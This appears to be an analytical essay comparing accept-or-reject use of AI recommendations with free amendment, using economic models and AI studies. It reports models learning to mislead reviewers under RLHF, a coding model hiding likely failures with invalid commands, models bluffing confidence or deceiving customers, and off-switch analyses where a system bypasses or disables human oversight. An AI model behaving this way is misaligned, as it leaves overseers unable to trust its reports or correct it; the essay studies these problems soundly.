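Bergemann and colleagues study a system of unknown bias, with the same squared losses and evenly spread facts as the farm example. The official fixes in advance what the system may do instead of judging each proposal. If every possible bias is toward generosity and none is very large, she does best with a single cap. Offering looser caps to systems that claim to be less biased doesn't help, because any system can make that claim. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be zero or $100 million. Their formulas imply that she should require a cut of at least $71 million, for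 a loss of 0.0044. If the bias were known to be $50 million, her loss would be 0.0023.

Testing the system first helps only in some cases. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, a capable system can pretend to be weak, but a weak one can't pretend to be capable. If more capable systems are less biased, the official can safely loosen the cap after good test results. If they are more biased, she would want to tighten it, and capable systems would avoid this by doing badly on the test, so she would learn nothing useful from it.

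*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who can't tell whether a system is aligned and can choose only which information it may use. More information makes an aligned system more helpful and a misaligned one more harmful. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing every problem to a system requires near-perfect alignment, but a person can reasonably hand one kind of problem to a moderately misaligned system if it knows enough more than they do. Similarly, in the committee model, the chamber can tolerate more bias when it is more uncertain.

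### Does free amendment lose as much as the theory predicts?

The case for accept-or-reject use assumes that a biased system will be vague when the official can edit its recommendation. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested this on eight language models. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent the receiver one message about it. The model was told that its payoff was highest if the receiver's action exceeded the true number by a given amount, from 0.01 to 0.12. When that amount is 0.12, the theory allows a message to distinguish only two intervals.

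The models simply stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models scored about 0.82 at the largest bias, while the theory's best equilibrium scores 0.18. These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximize their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

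If the farm system behaved like this, the official would do better if she could change its recommendation, which is the reverse of the committee argument. If she knew that it always added $50 million, she could subtract $50 million and get exactly the outcome she wanted. Under accept-or-reject use, she could not correct the bias. An exact correction does require knowing the bias. If the bias were equally likely to be zero or $100 million, she could subtract the average and would miss by $50 million each time, a loss of about 0.0025. That is still lower than the 0.0044 under the best cap.

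The models had this bias only because their instructions gave it to them, and they could have played more cleverly. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. A system trained to maximize its payoff might therefore be less transparent.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study an adviser that learns in this way. Their algorithm continually estimates how well each message serves it in each situation, and the receiver always responds as well as possible to the algorithm's current behavior. If the algorithm has any bias toward higher actions, its learning never settles. In the simulations, it typically sends the same message for all facts above some threshold. Below that threshold, it keeps inflating its reports, and the receiver keeps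 correcting for this. Both do better than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory.

Letting people freely amend recommendations may therefore lose less information than the 1987 model predicts. The evidence is limited, because Calvano and colleagues' algorithm is far simpler than a language model, and their receiver always knows how the algorithm currently behaves, which no official would. Neither study tested a setting where people could only accept or reject a recommendation.

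### If study costs almost nothing

An AI system may be able to analyze the farm economy in minutes, and the user or the company pays for the computing. If the analysis is no burden to the system, the system needs no reward for doing it. Limiting the official to accepting or rejecting the recommendations then helps the official only if it makes them more informative.

When study takes little effort, the alternatives to a closed rule also improve. With two informed members of opposite bias, an open rule left the chamber a loss of only 0.0007, but the second member often had too little reason to study. A second AI system removes that obstacle. It must be biased in the opposite direction from the first, though, and systems that companies train on similar data may well share the same bias.

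Bergemann and colleagues show that if the official could also set the systems' rewards, she could get two systems to choose actions as close to the right one as she likes. She doesn't need to know either system's bias, but she does need to know exactly how the two biases are related, for example that they are equal and opposite, which is a demanding requirement. She rewards each system according to the difference between their actions. That difference reveals both biases, and the rewards cancel them.

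The ease with which an AI system can study options also has a drawback, because the system can draft many recommendations and show the official the one that suits it best. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies this problem for treaties, mergers and similar proposals, and its reasoning applies to AI as well. In the paper's example, an option worth x to the proposer is worth 2 − x to the person who must approve it, and x averages 1, so an option picked at random is good for both sides. The proposer's favorite of three options averages 1.83, which leaves the approver 0.17 on average, so an approver who can't judge the proposal should accept it. With four options, the favorite averages 2.08, which leaves the approver −0.08 on average, so the approver should reject it.

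With eight options and a one-in-four chance that the approver can judge the proposal, the proposer offers something good for both sides 84% of the time. But an approver who can't judge the proposal accepts only about 17% of the time, and only 34% of proposals pass overall. Both sides would do better if the proposer offered an option at random. The proposer's average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the approver's from 0.10 to 1.03. Ali and colleagues also find that both sides can be worse off when the proposer gets better at finding options, because the approver becomes more suspicious.

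### A system that wants approval whatever the facts

If the system wants the largest possible subsidy whatever farmers earn, it is like the political adviser who always preferred the aggressive policy. A fixed rule for accepting or rejecting its recommendations gets no information from it, and a random veto works only if the official sets the right odds and sticks to them.

Letting the system commit in advance to a way of reporting wouldn't help much. Suppose 30% of the claims an official reviews deserve payment. With no advice, she rejects them all and is right 70% of the time. A system that wants claims paid could promise to recommend every deserving claim, plus an equal number of undeserving ones. Half of the recommended claims would then deserve payment, which gives her just enough reason to accept the recommendations. If she did, she would pay 60% of the claims and still be right 70%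 of the time.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, generalize this to a series of yes-or-no questions where the system's objective is to get as many yeses as possible. If the answers are independent, the person gains nothing from a system that reports in the way that best serves this objective. If the answers are related, she can gain something, because information about one is also information about the others, but she never gets more than one and a half times what she would get with no advice.

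A system may also have an incentive to get the official to delegate work to it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a system that earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it. The system first reports whether it is confident, and the user must delegate the task to see whether the system succeeds. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium because, if the user believed every report, she would attribute each failure to bad luck, and the system could bluff without penalty.

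In an example using their formulas, a finished task is worth 10 to the official, doing it herself costs 4, and delegating it costs 1. She should therefore delegate if the chance of success is above 70%. Half the tasks are easy for the system, and it succeeds at 90% of those and 30% of the rest. If it always claims confidence, its success rate is 60%, and she should ignore its claims. In the last round of the game, she should trust a confident report only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance the system is honest.

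Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the system's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it knew it would probably fail. They estimate that this eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation, mostly because it lost information that even a suspicious user could not recover. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' test, the models that inflated a number did much less harm, probably because the receiver could subtract the inflation. When the only possible reports are high and low, the receiver cannot tell a bluff from an honest claim.

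### Work that lives in one draft

When an AI system drafts a contract, a computer program or a detailed regulation, editing the draft may destroy some of its quality. In Hirsch and Shotts's model, a committee whose proposals lose quality when edited works harder under an open rule.

This argument favors free amendment of an AI system's drafts only if two conditions hold. First, the system must have some reason to avoid effort, or it will do its best under either procedure. Second, the official must be unable to get a regulation of the same quality that takes her own position. Often she can get one by telling the system to redraft the regulation the way she wants it. If the system complies and does the job equally well, quality is transferable, and free amendment loses its advantage in eliciting effort.

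### Asking again

An official who may only accept or reject a recommendation may still be able to amend it in practice. Suppose the system recommends a cut of $750 million, from which she infers that farmers' other income will rise by $800 million. She could reject the recommendation and ask for one that cuts $50 million more, accept it and change the figure afterwards, or take the forecast to another system. In each case she ends up with the policy she would have chosen if she had been free to amend. A system that predicted this would go back to being vague, like a committee whose chamber can't keep its promise not to amend.

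The accept-or-reject restriction can hold if asking for another recommendation is enough trouble. With a bias of $50 million, a corrected recommendation is usually worth 0.0025 to the official, and at most 0.01, when the system recommends a cut of $300 million. If the trouble of asking outweighs even 0.01, which is about an eighth of what she would lose by knowing nothing, she will never ask, and the system can rely on that. The trouble might be that great for an official with hundreds of recommendations to get through, but not for one who is setting the subsidy for the whole year.

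A button that lets the official request another version, but not give instructions, is a weaker kind of amendment. The official then chooses from a menu that the system writes. Ali and colleagues find that a menu can help both sides if it is broad compared with the number of options the proposer has, even when the approver can't judge those options. A narrow menu can make acceptance less likely than a single proposal would.

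### The off-switch game

Accept-or-reject use gives the official a veto, but a system that can act on its own might avoid it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has an incentive to wait for permission. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the machine off. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

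Suppose an AI system could pay a backlog of farm claims tonight. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the official would value this at 10 and a 20% chance that she would count it as a loss of 20. She knows which it is. Paying at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the system waits for her decision, she allows the payments only if they are good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting if the person judges perfectly, and is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad for her.

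The official may also make mistakes. If she presses the wrong button with probability e, waiting for her decision is worth 8 − 12e, so the system should wait only if she errs less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

They also derive an exact condition for a machine whose belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It should wait if:

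σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with the action's value) > |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

In this model of human error, the person allows an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), so a larger β means more mistakes. The condition for the machine to wait for the person then simplifies to β < σ²/(2|μ|), where μ is the action's expected value and σ is the standard deviation of the machine's estimate. If both are 1, the machine will wait for someone who has up to a 12% chance of wrongly stopping an action worth 1. If the standard deviation is 2, the limit rises to 38%. If it is 0.5, the limit falls to 0.03%, so a machine that confident will wait for almost nobody.

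Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty is accurate, and that an underconfident machine is ineffective. They also warn that in their model the machine can learn what the person wants only from her. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

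The committee and off-switch results both favor letting one side propose and the other veto, but for nearly opposite reasons. The committee knows the facts and disagrees with the chamber, and the closed rule rewards it with influence. In the off-switch game, the machine has no disagreement with the person and gains no influence by waiting. It waits because the person knows something it doesn't, and it has no reason to wait once it is sure of her wishes. The machine also has no motive to misreport, so the game explains why a system might accept a veto but not why it would report honestly under one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) looks at what the person tells the machine and finds that she has no reason to deceive it unless her own judgment is unreliable.

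### When the person sees less than the machine

An official who relies on an AI system for forecasts probably doesn't know whether its proposal is good for her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side part of the picture. In their example, a system has code that will delete some files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the person's operating system. Only the system knows which version the code suits, and only the person knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

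| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Person has the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the system always asks, she does best to allow the code when she has the new version and stop it otherwise, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the system runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. So a system sometimes does best to bypass a person's veto, even if it shares her goals completely and she never makes mistakes.

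Honest reporting would fix this. If the system could tell her which code it had, she could keep the final say and run the code only when it matched, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it sees, the other can safely make the decision alone. However, sharing only some information can make the system defer less, as can giving the person more information or the system less.

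Later models also include a penalty for supervision. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system chooses between acting and asking while the person chooses between trusting and overseeing, and she can't override it if it acts. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides and a penalty for each request and each check. In the farm-claims example, asking gains 4, so even a well-meaning system should stop asking if the penalties for a request and the official's check add up to more than 4.

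### Incentives in use and incentives in training

The committee model assumes an adviser who already has fixed goals and responds to the procedure. An AI system gets its goals, or whatever stands in for them, from training, so a ban on editing can affect its honesty both in use and in training. In use, the ban matters only if the system takes it into account when writing the recommendation. In training, the record of what people accepted or changed can shape how the next version behaves.

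An AI system would probably learn different things from records of edits than from records of approvals. Suppose the system recommends a cut of $750 million when the official would have chosen $800 million. If she may only accept or reject, she accepts, and training on that record rewards the $50 million bias along with the forecast. If she may amend freely, she changes the figure to $800 million, and the record shows the error. Training only on acceptance could be worse still, since it could turn a system that optimizes for outcomes into one that optimizes for approval regardless of the facts.

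The value of people's edits depends on their judgment, however. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that training can't directly reward a system for saying what it believes, because developers see only its behavior. Rewarding answers that an evaluator judges true has the same effect if the evaluator's mistakes are random. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, it may do better by exploiting the pattern than by being honest. An official who always underestimates farm income would train the system to underestimate it too.

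Training also gives the designer a tool that no legislature has over a committee. Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer who knows the system's bias can cancel it with a simple penalty. If the bias is $50 million, a penalty of 0.1 for each extra $1 billion of subsidy makes the system choose exactly what the official wants, without a veto or a cap.

If a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, the supervisor's own bias matters. Suppose the supervisor leans $100 million toward farmers and can see whether the stronger system has a bias of zero or $300 million. Bergemann and colleagues' formulas imply that the official should let the supervisor only approve or block the stronger system if the chance of the large bias is below about 9%. Between 9% and 12% she should let it set limits, and above 12% she should let it set the rewards. More power lets the supervisor use what it sees, but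 also lets it steer outcomes toward its own preference.

The table lists the favored procedure under each condition, taking the conditions one at a time.

| Condition | Favored procedure |
|---|---|
| The system cares about outcomes, leans slightly in a known direction, and is vague when the official can edit | Accept-or-reject use, or a cap if the official can commit to one |
| The system exaggerates by a steady amount that the official knows | Free amendment |
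| Study costs the system almost nothing | Accept-or-reject use only if it makes recommendations more informative; free amendment with two opposed systems may do better |
| The system picks from many options and the official can't judge them | A broad menu instead of a single proposal |
| The system wants approval whatever the facts | Neither; a random veto if the official can commit to one |
| Effort costs the system something, and editing destroys quality | Free amendment |
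| The official can cheaply ask again or edit afterwards | No difference; the system behaves as under free amendment |
| The system shares the official's goals but is unsure what she wants, and she judges well | Accept-or-reject use |
| The system shares her goals and sees things that she doesn't | Accept-or-reject use if it can tell her everything it sees; otherwise it should sometimes act alone |
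| Her responses train the next version, and she can recognize the right answer | Free amendment |

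## What do experiments show about approving AI recommendations and editing them?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model reports more or less honestly when people can edit its advice than when they can only accept or reject it. In a fairly simple test, the same model would forecast farm income with the same bias for two officials, and it would be told which one it was advising. One official would have to choose between the model's figure and current law, while the other could set any figure. The nearest evidence comes from studies of training, of language models as advisers in games, and of people who use AI advice.

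### Training on people's verdicts

Most developers train language models partly on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of this training when answers are hard to check. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

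| Task | Rise in approval after training | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that reviewers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

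The models became more likely to win approval but barely more likely to be right. After the models were trained with the first reward, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance.

The programming task shows how this can happen. Reviewers usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of their own tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed more difficult ones, and its code became harder to read.

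These results concern the system's incentives, because the system was rewarded in training for whatever answers the reviewers would accept. No group in the experiment could correct the answers, but corrections might not have helped much, since reviewers can't fix an error they fail to notice in three minutes. The models were also very small by current standards.

Companies now train models directly on what customers accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a system that suggests the next change to a programmer's code. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

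0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best to make a suggestion only when its estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the improvement came from making fewer suggestions.

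This reward encourages one kind of honesty, because the model scores higher if it makes no suggestion when its confidence is low. But an excellent suggestion earns the same reward as one that is just good enough to accept.

A later system from the same company learned from what users did after it changed their code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that code from the newly trained version stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Users could rewrite anything the model produced, so this setup is closer to free amendment.

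The model still found ways to avoid a bad score. At first the developers discarded examples with invalid tool commands, so the model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Both tricks hide the model's likely failures from the people scoring it, without requiring a false statement.

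*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a system on users' edits. If a system recommends a cut of $750 million and an official changes it to $800 million, a developer can train the system to produce $800 million, train it to prefer $800 million to $750 million, or penalize it for the size of the change. The penalty provides the least information because it doesn't show whether the recommended cut was too large or too small. Misra and colleagues found that combining these methods worked better than using any one alone.

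Their study supports using edits as training data, but it doesn't show that edits make a system more honest. Its users were simulated, and it measured how much they had to edit, not whether the final text was true. The analysis also assumes that users tend to edit toward the best answer, which fails if they all miss the same error. A wrong draft that nobody changes scores as well as a correct one, so training a model to minimize edits can amount to training it for approval.

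### Language models as advisers

In tests by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the models' messages contained far more information than the theory predicts, and bias reduced it less than predicted. When the bias rose from 0.01 to 0.12, the information fell by about 15%, compared with about 65% in the theory's best equilibrium.

However, vagueness would not have reduced the models' losses. The listener was a statistical procedure that Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted to each model's messages, so it corrected for any consistent exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, a model that reported the true number plus its bias had an expected loss of 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 if it had reported the two intervals that the theory predicts. In the 1987 model, by contrast, a committee is tempted to misreport its figure because the chamber has already settled how it will interpret the bill.

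Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness were advantageous. Their listener also had the same options in every test.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, varied whether the listener could still act on a message. They had 18 models play a two-player game with two choices, in which one player's gain was the other's loss. In the standard version, the model chose first and sent a message about its choice before the other player chose. In another version, the other player had already chosen, so the message could not affect the result. Each model played 144 rounds of each version.

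Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often when the message could still affect the other player. Chance would produce about one such result in 18 tests. This suggests that some models' honesty depends on whether the listener can act on what they say. But the test compares a listener who can respond with one who can't, and people can respond to a recommendation whether they may only accept or reject it or may edit it freely.

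Reminding models that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misstatements in eight of the 18 models. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' test, telling models to be honest made almost no difference, perhaps because they were already revealing nearly everything.

In bargaining, the listener can answer an offer with one of their own. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained over groceries for up to six rounds. In some trials, only one side knew the other's limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would take. GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). Average scores were between 1.01 and 1.26, where 1 means misleading but technically true. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models it rated, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

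The misleading messages didn't help the seller. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer still got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade. Theory predicts that the seller would get the larger share, partly because an informed seller could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't test that procedure, which would have been close to a closed rule. They found that training the models to maximize profit made them better bargainers and less honest, so training can create an incentive to mislead even if misleading doesn't benefit an untrained model.

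Other work varies the adviser's incentives or the listener's information:

- Researchers at Notre Dame and Columbia tested 18 models as customer-service agents in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). They first checked that a model knew what the company owed a customer and then gave it a reason to deny it. The amount of deception varied widely between models and between types of business. Training for honesty reduced it.
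- The simulations in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) let an adviser and a listener learn from repeated play. When the listener could see little of its surroundings, the adviser usually recommended only what suited itself. Its advice served the listener better when the listener could see more, although less so when their goals were further apart.
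- Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that a listener who can commit to ignoring an adviser can bargain for better information. They used two language models to calculate how such games would end, so their results don't show how honest a model would be as the adviser.

The first two studies concern incentives, and the second suggests that an official's own knowledge may matter as much as her right to edit. None of the studies compares a listener who can only accept or reject a recommendation with one who can amend it.

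### What people do with advice they can edit

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardized test and offered them an imperfect statistical model that forecast better than most of them did. In one study, roughly 70% of people who could adjust the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with just under half of those who couldn't. It made little difference whether they could move a forecast by ten percentile points or only two. People who could adjust the model also forecast better, because more of them used it.

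The experiment tests how people use advice, since a statistical model doesn't respond to their right to edit. But it suggests a possible compromise between accept-or-reject use and free amendment, which is to allow limited edits. Suppose an official may change a system's figure by at most $20 million, and the system's preferred cut is $750 million while hers is $800 million. If the system accounts for her using the full allowance, it recommends $730 million, and she raises this to $750 million. By the logic of the 1987 model, the system then has the same influence, and so the same incentive to reveal its forecast, as if she couldn't edit. If Dietvorst and colleagues' result carries over, she would also be more willing to use the system. If the system doesn't account for her edits, it recommends $750 million and she raises this to $770 million, which removes $20 million of its $50 million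 bias.

Newer studies find that people often follow AI advice when they shouldn't. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants answered questions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its answer, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, but people without AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. The study varied how much the AI explained, so its results can't show whether a right to edit would have helped.

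Participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) could question a language model before answering, and some found its mistakes this way. But they routinely deferred to it, and as a group they were no more accurate than the model alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which people and AI together often did worse than the AI alone, because people followed advice that was worse than their own judgment.

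People who can edit AI suggestions may not do so. The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) could accept a suggested passage, ask for another or type their own text. Some modified the suggestions, but accepting was the easiest option, and writers were often willing to keep a passage as long as it didn't contradict what they believed. A small, steady bias in a subsidy forecast wouldn't contradict much that an official believes, so an official with full power to amend the forecast might leave it in.

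Requiring people to give reasons might make them more careful, but the experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) can't show whether it helps them reject flawed AI suggestions. Students received eight AI suggestions about their writing, four sound and four flawed, and could only accept or reject them. One group of 65 had to justify each decision, and another group of 65 didn't. Because of a technical error, students in the second group who wanted to accept only some suggestions couldn't select more than one, so the researchers didn't analyze which suggestions that group chose.

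### How often people approve what AI agents propose

AI agents that write and run code often ask for permission before each action, so their users make accept-or-reject decisions on a large scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. It also reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by their 750th session.

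Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic therefore replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

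Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automatic checker. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful if a mistake could have damaged their own files. But the setting alone doesn't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5% within a session.

The test measures how people review requests, not how honestly a system makes them. It matters for incentives only if a system accounts for the chance of rejection. Suppose a system gains if a harmful action gets through and loses if the reviewer catches it. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, the loss must be more than six times the gain to deter the system. If they catch 5%, it must be more than 19 times the gain. The veto in the 1987 model works because the chamber considers every bill, but a reviewer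 often doesn't consider her fiftieth request.

People review larger decisions more carefully. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A user who rejects a plan can usually explain what is wrong and get a revised version, so some of these rejections probably worked as amendments.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to decide not to use it, to stop it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice.

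The power to disregard a recommendation seems to go beyond a veto. If a system recommends cutting someone's benefit by €100 a month, an official with only a veto must choose between that cut and the current payment. An official who can disregard the recommendation can decide the case as if the system had never made one, and might cut the benefit by €40 instead. In the committee model's terms, she has an open rule. When the decision is yes or no, a veto and a power to amend are equivalent.

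Article 14 doesn't require an interface that lets people edit the output directly. A company could probably comply with a screen that offers only "accept" and "reject", as long as the official can then make her own decision. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article adds something closer to a pure approval procedure. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

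The article regulates people's powers but does not address the system's incentives to be honest. In the 1987 model, a system that expected officials to use their power to override would be like a committee under an open rule. A system that expected them to approve almost everything would be in a stronger position than a committee under a closed rule, because its recommendations would pass even when current law was better.
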